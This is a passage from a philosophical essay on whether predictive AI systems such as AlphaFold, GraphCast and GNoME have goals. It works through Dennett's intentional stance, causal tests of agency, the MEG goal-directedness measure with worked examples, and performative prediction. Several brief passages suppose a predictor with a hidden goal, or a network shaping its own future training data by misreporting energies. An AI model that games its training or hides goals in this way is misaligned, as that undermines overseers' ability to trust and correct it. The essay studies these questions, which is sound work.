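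A system's training history also doesn't settle what its goal is. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that a system trained by reinforcement learning may not adopt its reward as its goal. The irrigation controller's reward depended on green crops, but its frozen table might serve equally well as a device for keeping the tank full until August.

These objections make it easier to say that the chess transformer has a goal, but they give much less support to the same claim about AlphaFold. Someone who thinks only present behaviour matters still has to find something in AlphaFold's behaviour that looks like pursuing a goal.

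### What "AlphaFold wants low error" would predict

Dennett's account is the best-known one that doesn't depend on a system's history. *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the idea of a system whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to it. Someone who takes the "intentional stance" assumes that a system has certain beliefs and desires, then works out what it would do if it acted sensibly on them. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which involves using the laws of physics, and the design stance, which involves assuming that a thing will work as its makers intended, as most people do with an alarm clock.

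Dennett, in *True Believers*, describes two opposing views of belief. On one, whether a person has a belief is an objective fact about what is inside them, like whether they have a virus. On the other, it is a matter of interpretation, like whether they have style or talent. Dennett himself counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system (quoted in List 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*).

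The word "usefully" matters because one can invent desires for anything. A lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a critical commentary, reports Dennett's answer that attributing this desire doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett takes a closer case, describing a thermostat as closing a switch because it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees, wants it at 65, and thinks that closing the switch will help. He contrasts this with an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Knowing that all these movements are for getting food lets us predict new ones, and a description of the animal's physiology probably wouldn't reveal what they have in common.

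Now compare two descriptions of AlphaFold:

- AlphaFold wants low error.
- AlphaFold approximates the function that takes a protein's sequence to its recorded structure.

For a typical protein, both descriptions lead us to expect a structure close to the recorded one. But to predict anything from a desire, we must also attribute a belief, in this case about what the structure is. Without running the network, we could estimate that belief only from the protein's actual structure and AlphaFold's past accuracy. The second description already lets us make the same prediction from that information.

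The descriptions differ when there is more than one way to reduce the error. A biologist who wanted the right answer would spend longer on a hard protein, and might ask for the sequence again if half of it seemed to be missing. AlphaFold 2 puts every protein through the same fixed series of steps and predicts a structure for whatever sequence it receives. This doesn't prove that it lacks the desire for the right answer, because it can't do anything else. But on Dennett's test, we should attribute a desire only if doing so improves our predictions, and here it either adds nothing or leads us to expect behaviour that never occurs. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* similarly points out that we wouldn't say a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges and crawled to the pantry to fetch apples.

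Jumper and colleagues' remark that the network "searches" for a structure is more useful, because it suggests that extra layers will help most with hard proteins. However, an engineer would expect the same of any program that improves an answer in stages, without assuming that the program has desires.

A system can approximate a function and still have a goal. AlphaZero approximates a function from board positions to good moves, but the only short way to say which moves it will favour is to say that they tend to lead to wins, which means mentioning what happens after the move. AlphaFold's function can be described completely in terms of proteins and their recorded shapes, without mentioning anything that happens after the output. *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a forum post, says of similar predictive models that "the action is the goal". One could call low error AlphaFold's goal in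 this sense, but then a pocket calculator would also have a goal, that of giving correct sums.

Applied this way, Dennett's test finds no goal worth ascribing to AlphaFold, which matches the result of Butlin's account. The two give different results for the chess transformer, whose moves we can predict by assuming that it wants to win, except when it plays aimlessly in winning positions. Dennett's test also allows a system to have a goal to a greater or lesser degree, and researchers have built numerical measures based on the test.

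### Recent disagreements

Several authors writing in 2025 and 2026 reject the idea that a system's training history determines whether it has goals. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) discusses AlphaFold by name. The verdicts given here for the other works are inferences from the general conditions those works set out.

List agrees with Dennett that we should ask whether treating a system as an agent helps to explain it. Dennett thinks being explicable in this way is what makes something an agent, whereas List takes it as evidence that the system really is one, just as the success of theories that include gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Training history plays no part in List's account, so the chess transformer and the swampman could both be agents.

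List also answers the objection that AI systems can't have goals because they are "just" running an algorithm. A computer can be described as electricity moving through chips, but it is still correct to say that it is running a word processor. AlphaFold, however, also has a high-level description that doesn't mention goals, "it approximates this function", and that description is simpler than one that gives it a goal.

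List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of possible states. AlphaFold might well have beliefs in this sense. List draws on an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that training a model only to reduce a loss can still give it belief-like states, because an accurate picture of the world helps it to predict. A desire is harder to identify in AlphaFold. The loss ranks possible outputs, but the frozen network does not need to represent the loss.

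An experiment could change this verdict. List holds that a mental state causes an action if the action would not happen without the state and would still happen with it in similar circumstances. Researchers could look for a state in AlphaFold that they can alter to make the network output a different structure, such as the least likely one, without changing its information about the protein. Finding one would be some evidence that AlphaFold has a goal separate from that information. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal.

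Chai and Railton report that people don't typically consider AlphaFold an agent, because it takes no actions other than prediction and categorisation. By itself this is a weak argument, since a prediction can be an action on Dretske's conditions. A better reason follows from their view that agency is a matter of degree in seven respects: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva counts as a simple agent because it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. AlphaFold represents proteins in far more detail than a larva represents anything, but it doesn't compare the expected value of different behaviours or revise its expectations based on the results.

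On a stricter view, no current AI system has agency. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that people set the purposes of these systems from outside, and that any randomness in their behaviour is also a design decision. If so, neither AlphaFold nor AlphaZero would have agency. But whether a system has a goal doesn't depend on where the goal came from. In Chai and Railton's example of a driverless taxi, the passenger chooses the destination, but the car still has to work out how to get there.

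*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) ties goal-directedness to having preferences about one's environment, and says that a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. AlphaFold would have no goal by this standard, because its training loss compared its outputs with recorded structures and did not favour one state of the outside world over another.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. This is perhaps the most helpful idea for explaining why people say that AlphaFold "tries". If the system is the frozen network, it turns a sequence into a structure and stops. If it also includes the training program, the combined system keeps changing the weights until the error falls, and would repair the damage if someone scrambled a few of them. This larger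 system, which exists only during training, comes much closer to meeting Nagel's test, with low error as its goal.

Motivation requires more than a goal, and some philosophers doubt that even game-playing AI systems have it. AI & Humanity's *Desire homuncularism* suggests that complex desires must be built from simpler ones, and that AlphaGo, which lacks the simpler ones, doesn't "really care" about anything. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a 2026 talk about whether AI systems could have good or bad experiences, Butlin points out that in standard training the reward arrives after the network has processed an input, so it can't affect how the network processed that input. AlphaFold's loss likewise came after each prediction, so it could not have motivated the network to make that prediction.

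Butlin contrasts this with AlphaGo's value network, which evaluates possible future positions during a game and so affects which move the program makes. AlphaFold's closest counterpart is its confidence estimate. People often generate several structures and keep the one with the highest confidence, but they or the surrounding software make that choice, and the estimate doesn't change the coordinates of the structure it describes.

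## What do formal measures say about a model that cannot act?

For Dennett, a system has a goal if treating it as a goal-seeker helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's outputs by assuming it pursues a certain outcome than by guessing at random.

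Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can see the cheese and moves one way or the other. Calculating its MEG takes four steps:

1. Draw a causal diagram. Here the position of the cheese affects the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose a candidate goal and write it as a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
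3. Work out how a mouse with that goal would behave at each level of competence. For each level, take the behaviour that earns that much utility on average and is otherwise as random as possible, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.)
4. Find which of these behaviours best predicts what the mouse actually does, and compare its predictions with a random guess.

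In symbols, the score of a system with behaviour π is

MEG(π) = max over π\* of E [ Σ ( log π\*(output | input) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π\* ranges over the behaviours from step 3, n is the number of possible outputs, E is the average over what the system actually does, and the sum covers all its decisions. For a single decision, π\* gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). β represents competence, with 0 meaning the system chooses at random and a very large value meaning it nearly always chooses the best option.

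Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting β is log 2, which gives the right move a weight of 2 and the wrong one a weight of ½. The probability of the right move is therefore 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

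A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts the mouse's moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign on the score of any system that does worse than chance.

For a model that takes no actions, the most important result is their Proposition 3.3, which says that a system scores zero towards anything its outputs cannot influence. If the mouse's moves made no difference to whether it got the cheese, every way of behaving would earn the same average utility. The most random way to earn that utility would be to move completely at random, so step 3 would produce only random behaviour, which predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance.

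### The rain forecaster's score

We can do the same calculation for the rain forecaster. Suppose that it outputs only "wet" or "dry", and that the town has ten equally common weather charts, each always followed by wet weather or always by dry. The forecaster is frozen, and it is right for eight of the charts and wrong for the other two.

The forecaster's score towards tomorrow's weather is 0, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. The score would still be 0 if the forecaster were right about all ten charts.

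The forecast does affect whether the forecast is correct. If the utility is +1 for a correct forecast and −1 for a wrong one, the calculation is the same as for the mouse, and the forecaster scores 0.19. It would score 0.69 if it got all ten charts right.

We could also choose a utility function that rewards whatever the forecaster outputs for each chart, including its two mistakes. Assuming that goal predicts every output perfectly, so the score is 0.69, the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic system has the maximum score towards its own outputs if the utility functions are flexible enough. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful.

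| Candidate goal | Score, right on 8 charts | Score, right on all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's weather | 0 | 0 |
| A correct forecast | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| The outputs it actually gives | 0.69 | 0.69 |

So whether the forecaster looks goal-directed depends on the variable we choose. The size of the score also depends on how we describe the outputs. If we sorted rainfall into four bands instead of two, the maximum score would rise from log 2 (0.69) to log 4 (1.39).

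The score towards a correct forecast isn't simply a measure of accuracy either. In a less predictable town, each chart might be followed by its usual weather only 80 per cent of the time. A forecaster that always outputs the usual weather would also be right 80 per cent of the time, but it would score 0.69, because it gives the best possible forecast for every chart.

A positive score is weak evidence of a goal, because MEG compares the goal only with random guessing. AlphaFold's outputs are far from random and usually close to the recorded structures, so it would score highly for the goal of accuracy. But describing AlphaFold as approximating a function explains those outputs equally well without mentioning a goal.

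A low score doesn't prove that a system has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues say it shows only a lack of evidence, since the system may be pursuing something nobody thought to measure. A zero under Proposition 3.3 doesn't prove the absence of a goal either. A farmer who badly wants rain but can't affect the weather would score 0 for that goal. The farmer's other behaviour, such as checking the sky every hour, would still show the wish, but AlphaFold's only behaviour is to output a structure.

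### Would the system adapt?

An earlier method, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, does compare the goal-seeking description with an alternative, by estimating the probability that a system is an agent and the probability that it is "just a device". In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method relies only on what the system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water perfectly, so the method could wrongly classify it as an agent.

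"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions began to have different effects. A firm that wants profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse on ice. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse moves where it intends 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it heads left. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, heading left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that had learned about the change would switch.

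Further experiments show what the mouse wants. If its moves no longer affected anything, it should stop adapting to changes in the ice or the cheese. It should also stop adapting to changes in the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. That result would show that it cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

The answer also depends on whether we include the process that created the system. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent.

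Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Suppose a leak starts emptying the irrigation controller's tank every July. Saving water in June is now pointless, but a frozen controller would still keep the valve shut. Further training would teach it to open the valve in June, for a reward of 2 instead of 0. So the training process counts as an agent, but the frozen policy generally doesn't.

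### A predictor that counts as an agent

One of the examples in *Discovering Agents* contains a predictor. Many reinforcement-learning programs have two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor follows the critic's advice. If R is the reward that follows and Y is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, the critic is optimising

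−(R − Y)²

If the critic predicts 4 and the reward is 7, this equals −9, whereas a prediction of 7 would have given 0. The formula is the negative of the rain forecaster's squared error.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents in this program, the actor and the critic. The actor's utility is Y, the reward the critic predicts for its action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², which measures the accuracy of that prediction. The critic would adapt if actions began to lead to different states, but only because those states affect the reward it has to predict.

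Unlike AlphaFold's predictions, the critic's predictions guide the actor, so they affect the rewards that the critic then has to predict. We can check whether this difference matters by applying the test to the original rain forecaster, which predicts rainfall in millimetres and has no effect on it.

In the earlier example, with a 30 per cent chance of 10 mm of rain and otherwise none, training on squared error pushed the forecast towards 3 mm. If the score were instead the absolute difference between forecast and rainfall, a forecast of 3 mm would have an expected error of 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.2 and a forecast of 0 mm would have an expected error of 3, so training would push the forecast towards zero. If every forecast got the same score, the slope would be zero and training would change nothing. The forecaster and its training program together therefore adapt to changes in how forecasts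 affect the score, and stop adapting when forecasts don't affect it. They count as an agent whose goal is a good score, even though they have no influence on the weather.

### AlphaFold with and without its training

The frozen AlphaFold isn't an agent by this definition, because it would return the same structure for the same sequence even if we changed the effects of its outputs. But training would have produced a different network if Jumper and colleagues had scored only the protein's backbone and ignored its side chains. AlphaFold together with its training therefore does count as an agent, and its goal is a good training score.

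This conflicts with Butlin's account in two of the four cases below.

| System | Butlin | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigation controller with its training | Has a goal | Agent |
| Irrigation controller, frozen | Has a goal | Not an agent |
| AlphaFold with its training | No goal | Agent |
| AlphaFold, frozen | No goal | Not an agent |

The two accounts differ on the frozen controller because Butlin thinks that learning of the right kind is enough, even if the system can no longer learn, while Kenton and colleagues require that the system would still adapt. They also differ on AlphaFold's training. Butlin requires the training to take account of how outputs change later inputs, but for Kenton and colleagues it is enough that outputs change the score.

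Each account has a result that is hard to accept. If AlphaFold's training gives it a goal, a spreadsheet program that fits a straight line to points by adjusting the slope until the error is as small as possible has a goal too. Butlin has to say that the frozen controller is still pursuing a goal when it saves water every June in a tank that leaks every July, though this looks more like a habit. The two accounts agree about the frozen AlphaFold, the version biologists use.

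The result of the causal test also depends on which variables we include. If we leave the training score out of the diagram, the forecast affects nothing else in it, and the test identifies no agent. Kenton and colleagues accept this and call a choice of variables a frame. Abel and colleagues later built on that remark when they argued that agency depends on a frame of reference.

Some choices of variable are still better than others. Kenton and colleagues advise including a variable only if it is clear how to measure it and how to intervene on it. AlphaFold's training loss meets both conditions, because a program calculated it and an engineer could have altered it. Accuracy in use meets them less clearly, because when a biologist runs AlphaFold on a protein that nobody has studied experimentally, no one may ever compare the prediction with a measured structure. Accuracy is therefore more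 plausible as a goal of the training process than of the frozen network. The same doubt applies to the frozen forecaster's 0.19.

MacDermott and colleagues were inspired by *Discovering Agents* but criticise its method for treating some variables as "mechanisms", which set how other variables behave, without defining what makes something a mechanism. Under that method, the same mouse counts as an agent only if the diagram labels its mechanisms, whereas its MEG is the same with or without the labels. MEG's weakness is that it covers only the situations a system actually meets, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if a single early move leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that combining MEG with experiments like those in *Discovering Agents* might fix this.

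### Measures from 2026

There is still no standard method for measuring goal-directedness, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states. The paper argues for looking inside a model as well as at its behaviour, partly since a model that has a goal may still fail at the task because it lacks the ability.

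Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal square. When it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The moves alone don't show whether the model was pursuing the key or was distracted by it. The researchers also trained small "probe" networks on the model's internal activity, and these recovered a rough map of the grid, including the position of the goal, and plans for several moves ahead.

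AlphaFold doesn't take a route through a grid that researchers could compare with the best one, but they could probe the network. Jumper and colleagues did something similar when they read out its intermediate structures. They recovered its current estimate of the protein's shape, which isn't evidence of a goal.

Chiappetta and Mahari's *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) proposes another new measure, the Functional Intentionality Test. It rates a system on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, based partly on how American courts have understood intent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, describes the lowest level of purpose as having no goal representation and purely reactive behaviour. AlphaFold fits the second part of this description, but a test of behaviour can't establish that the network contains no goal representation. The test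 also checks whether a goal stays stable over several turns, whereas AlphaFold gives one answer and stops.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to build an AI system that makes predictions without regard to their effects. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* defines a property that such a predictor should have, called consequence-invariance. Roughly, swapping two possible futures that are equally likely given everything known beforehand should not change how the predictor treats them.

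In their example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and a forecast of "right" makes a move to the right more likely. The world is symmetrical around zero, so a consequence-invariant forecaster that favours right when the marker is at 4 must favour left equally strongly when it is at −4. A forecaster steering the marker towards 5 would favour right in both places, so consequence invariance excludes it. Consequence invariance doesn't exclude a forecaster that steers the marker towards zero, because that behaviour is symmetrical.

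This property is an unreliable test for goals, because a predictor can fail it through an innocent error that happens to be lopsided, while one that gives the same answer to every question passes. Bengio and colleagues also say that the property is hard to check from a system's outputs, so they require instead that training not favour a predictor because of what happens when people use its predictions.

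AlphaFold's training seems to meet the informal version of this requirement, since it compared outputs with a fixed set of known answers. It would violate the requirement if developers chose between versions of AlphaFold by how well their predictions turned out after release. Under the result from *Discovering Agents*, AlphaFold's training can count as an agent that aims at a good score. It can still have no preference about the future, because the answers that determine the score already exist.

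Training of this kind could still accidentally produce a predictor with a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of getting a dangerous predictor, but the limit is low only if such predictors are rare to begin with and training doesn't happen to favour them.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. The forecaster seems to support this view, because its score is 0, 0.19 or 0.69 depending on the candidate goal.

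Several of their examples concern outcomes that a system can't affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering about looks the same as searching for cheese. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random moves reach the black hole as well as any others. MEG is 0 in such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so strictly speaking every behaviour is equally directed towards the outcome. This isn't a serious problem if the score measures evidence, because the mouse's behaviour can't be evidence that it wants an outcome it can't affect.

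Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows the same difficulty. They scored the best policy for a grid with a goal region four squares long. It scored 18.9 against the actual reward and 35.4 against the utility function they found that best explained its moves. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its moves better.

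Researchers can distinguish some candidate goals by finding cases where those goals would lead to different outputs. Suppose a town's rain gauge always reads 1 mm too low on wet days. On those days, a forecaster that aims to match the gauge would output lower numbers than one that aims to match the actual rain. But this method distinguishes only one pair of goals at a time, and the available cases will always leave other pairs undistinguished.

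Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The test was narrow because it used only raw weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of classifiers may partly explain the result. Arghal and colleagues probed a network's activity instead of its weights and did find the position of the goal, but a network can represent a position without having the goal of reaching it.

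In reply to the general objection, *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that these measures make the interpretation explicit, because each score is relative to a stated candidate goal. Being relative doesn't make a score arbitrary. A passenger sitting on a train has a speed of zero relative to the train and perhaps 200 km/h relative to the track, and both figures are correct. Similarly, anyone who uses the same ten charts and the same utility function will get 0.19 for the forecaster. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

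AlphaFold's output can't change the shape that a protein already has, so its MEG towards that shape is zero whichever utility function we choose. This result doesn't extend to what a chemist does after reading the output, because AlphaFold's predictions can influence that.

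## Do feedback loops around a predictor give it a goal?

It is only roughly true that these models have no action channel. AlphaFold can't change a protein's shape and GraphCast can't change the weather, but both networks take some of their own outputs as inputs, GNoME's predictions affect which crystals enter its next round of training, and people act on published forecasts.

A feedback loop alone doesn't give a system a goal. A microphone and a nearby loudspeaker can form a loop, but nobody thinks the resulting howl has a goal. The irrigation controller was different because its training credited closing the valve in June for the reward in August. The table shows which loops around predictors assign this kind of credit, and which pass through the world outside the computer.

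| Loop | Do outputs affect later inputs? | Does training credit outputs for later results? | Does the loop reach the outside world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2's repeated passes | Yes | No | No |
| GraphCast's multi-step training | Yes | Yes, up to three days ahead | No |
| GNoME's rounds of discovery | Yes | No | No |
| Published forecasts about people | Yes | Not usually | Yes |
| Protein design through AlphaFold | Yes | No | Only if someone makes the protein |

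### AlphaFold's recycling

AlphaFold 2 runs its network four times, and each pass after the first also receives results from the previous pass, including the predicted atom positions. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling, and report that it improves accuracy markedly with little extra training time. During training, the number of passes varies randomly from one to four, according to *FastFold* (2022), a paper on speeding up that training.

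Backpropagation works backwards from the error through the calculations that produced it to find how the loss changes with each weight. In AlphaFold, backpropagation stops at the start of the final pass. *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, a commentary by the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, explains that training uses the loss from only one pass. Training treats the results of earlier passes as fixed inputs, like the protein's sequence, so it never changes a weight because of what an early pass did for a later one.

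Early passes still help later ones. All the passes share the same weights, and in training any of them may be the last, so training pushes every pass to output an accurate structure from whatever it receives. An accurate structure also happens to be a good starting point for the next pass. As AlQuraishi points out, this encourages the network to get the structure right early.

In *RecycleNet*, Koehler, Wald and colleagues (2023) used the same technique on a network that outlines organs and tumours in medical scans. They trained it with at most three passes, but on a set of abdominal scans its accuracy kept rising as they increased the number towards seven. Its average overlap with the correct outlines was 83.75 per cent, compared with 82.96 for a standard network. They suggest that the random number of passes gives the network an incentive to pass on information that the next pass can use.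 But their training, like AlphaFold's, has no term that rewards a pass for producing information that is useful only later. A simpler explanation is that they trained the network to improve rough answers, and it can improve its own.

Koehler and colleagues backpropagated only through the last pass because including the others would have taken too much memory. If having a goal depends on whether training assigns credit across passes, then whether such a network has a goal could depend on how much memory its developers had.

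Within a single pass, AlphaFold 2 does something that looks more like a sacrifice. Its last part treats each amino acid as a free-floating piece, and Jumper and colleagues observed that the intermediate structures often break the protein's chain. This allows the network to adjust every part of the protein at once, without keeping the chain connected. Backpropagation does run through the layers of a pass, so training could favour breaking the chain in one layer if that leads to a better structure a few layers later.

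A chess player who gives up a knight to win the queen does something similar. However, the early layers of any deep network, even one that recognises pandas, produce numbers that are useful only to later layers. If this were enough for a goal, almost every neural network would have one.

### GraphCast's longer forecasts

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast to predict only one step ahead for the first 300,000 updates. For the last 11,000, they fed its forecasts back in as inputs, starting with two steps in a row and adding another every thousand updates until they reached twelve, or three days of weather. They backpropagated through the whole sequence, so an early forecast's effect on later ones could influence the updates.

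A two-day version of the rain forecaster shows the difference this makes. Suppose it forecasts 2 mm for the first day, and 2 mm falls. For the second day it multiplies its first forecast by 1.5 and gets 3 mm, but 2 mm falls again. The squared errors are 0 and 1.

If backpropagation stops between the two days, as it does between AlphaFold's passes, training does not push the first forecast up or down. If it runs through both days, the slope of the total error with respect to the first forecast is 2 × (3 − 2) × 1.5 = 3, so training lowers that forecast. This makes the first day's forecast wrong because doing so improves the second day's. With the multiplier fixed, the total error is lowest when the first forecast is about 1.54 mm. The second forecast is then 2.31 mm, and the total error falls from 1 to about 0.31.

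In practice, training would correct the multiplier too. But Lam and colleagues found that training GraphCast on longer runs of forecast steps did change its forecasts, making them better at long range and also blurrier. The change came from about 3.5 per cent of the training updates, at a learning rate more than 3,000 times lower than the earlier peak.

This is the closest any of the three predictors comes to meeting Butlin's condition that training must use information about how outputs change later inputs. One reply is that the twelve steps are a single calculation, which could be written as one long formula that takes two snapshots of the weather and gives twelve forecasts, each with its own correct answer. Training that formula would be ordinary supervised learning, and the early steps would be like the early layers of a deep network.

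AlphaZero's moves change which positions arise and therefore who wins. GraphCast's forecasts change its next input but not the weather record it has to match, so it can do better later only by producing a more useful input. This is a better reason for treating them differently than the fact that GraphCast's loop runs inside a computer, because AlphaZero's games against itself also run inside one.

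So if this training did give GraphCast a goal, it would be very narrow, such as keeping its error low over three days of forecasts, and not a preference for one kind of weather over another. The network is also frozen after training, so a user who needs only the next six hours still gets a forecast shaped by twelve-step training, even though no later steps will build on it.

### GNoME's search for crystals

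GNoME's loop is larger, and the network is only one part of it. Merchant and colleagues repeated the following cycle six times:

1. A program proposes new crystals by swapping some or all of the atoms of one element in a known crystal for another. Over the whole project it proposed more than a billion.
2. Ten networks predict the energy of each proposal, trying it at 20 slightly different volumes.
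3. A filter keeps the proposals that look stable or nearly so, within 50 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. For each chemical formula, it passes on only the structure with the lowest predicted energy.
4. Density functional theory, the quantum-mechanical approximation that supplies GNoME's correct answers, gives an energy for each one.
5. These energies join the training data, and the team trains new networks. The crystals that proved stable also become starting points for the next round of proposals.

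A parallel search started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random structures for each promising formula.

In the first round, fewer than 6 per cent of the crystals that the filter passed on were stable. In the search that started from formulas, the figure was below 3 per cent. By the end, the figures were above 80 and 33 per cent. The project found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known materials. Many of these would decompose into others on the list, which left 381,000 new stable crystals.

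The network's outputs clearly affect the data it later receives, but the network only predicts an energy. The filter then selects crystals using a threshold that Merchant and colleagues chose. If they had set the filter to keep the least stable crystals, the same network would have guided a search for those.

The loop does affect which of the network's mistakes get corrected. If the network predicts that a crystal lies 30 thousandths of an electronvolt above stability and the true figure is 90, the crystal passes the filter, the energy calculation reveals the mistake, and the next network is trained on the result. If the network predicts 90 for a crystal that is actually stable, the filter rejects the crystal and nobody calculates its energy, so the mistake will persist unless similar crystals happen to correct it.

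In principle, a network could make its next round easier by predicting high energies for the crystals it handles poorly, which would keep them out of the training data. But nothing in GNoME's training would favour this strategy. Each network's loss measured only how well it matched the energies already in the data, not what would happen in the next round. Merchant and colleagues also settled on a network design early on, instead of picking the design whose later rounds went best.

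The whole GNoME pipeline is a better candidate for having a goal than any of its networks. It searches for stable crystals from many starting points and uses its failures to improve the search. It would also find different crystals if the team changed the filter. But its feedback loop runs entirely on computers, because the energies come from calculations. Experimenters have made 736 of the crystals independently of GNoME, so these crystals can be used to check its predictions but did not result from them.

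### Forecasts that change what they forecast

When a forecast is about people, the feedback loop can run through the outside world. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this made economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts his argument that any forecast with enough authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Computer scientists now call a prediction "performative" if it affects what it predicts.

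Some performative predictions defeat themselves. Suppose that with no forecast, drivers would face a delay of 30 minutes at a bridge, and that every 2 minutes of forecast delay persuades enough drivers to stay away to cut the real delay by 1 minute. If the forecast is *p* minutes, then

actual delay = 30 − *p* ÷ 2

A forecast of 30 minutes produces a delay of 15. If the developers retrain the forecaster on that result, it will predict 15, and the delay will be 22.5. With further retraining, the forecasts go to 22.5, then 18.75, and gradually settle at 20, where the forecast and the delay agree. Morgenstern's critics, including Herbert Simon, argued that such a match exists as long as outcomes change smoothly with the forecast.

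The forecaster reached 20 without modelling its effect on the drivers, because each retraining moved it towards the latest delays. Retraining can also move the forecast away from 20. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, so that the delay was 50 − 1.5*p*, a forecast of 20 would still produce a delay of 20. But a forecast of 22 would lead to delays of 17, then 24.5, then 13.25, each further from 20 than the last.

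*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the general case as a cycle in which developers optimise a model and people's use of it then changes the data. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) mentions models of share prices, which inform the trades that set those prices, and the property website Zillow, whose estimates affect what houses sell for. Sometimes people make a prediction in order to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that a patient will develop a disease so that doctors can prevent it, which makes the prediction wrong if they succeed.

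Researchers measure a model's success in these settings by its performative risk, which is its average loss on the data that arise once people use it. This can differ from its loss on past data. The cloud-seeding company's flights bring exactly 6 mm of rain whenever the forecast exceeds 5 mm. A forecast of 3 mm fits past weather best, but a forecast of 6 mm has lower performative risk because it leads the company to produce exactly that much rain.

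Retraining wouldn't normally move the forecast from 3 to 6. While the forecaster outputs 3, the company never flies, so the new data look like the old data and the forecast stays at 3. But suppose a glitch once pushes the forecast up to 5.5. The company flies, 6 mm falls, and the developers retrain on the new data. The forecaster learns to output 6 on such evenings, and from then on it is right every time. A forecast of 6 is therefore evidence of a goal only if we can rule out a history like this one.

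Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts in this way, and a protein's shape doesn't respond to predictions. Predictions could, however, have a small effect on the shape that gets recorded. Experimenters now use AlphaFold's predictions to help work out new structures from X-ray and electron-microscope data. If a prediction influences how they interpret an unclear measurement, it may also influence the structure they deposit in the Protein Data Bank. A future model trained on that archive would then learn partly from AlphaFold's predictions. The measurements limit this effect, and AlphaFold's own training ended before the effect could begin.

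### Incentives that training doesn't reveal
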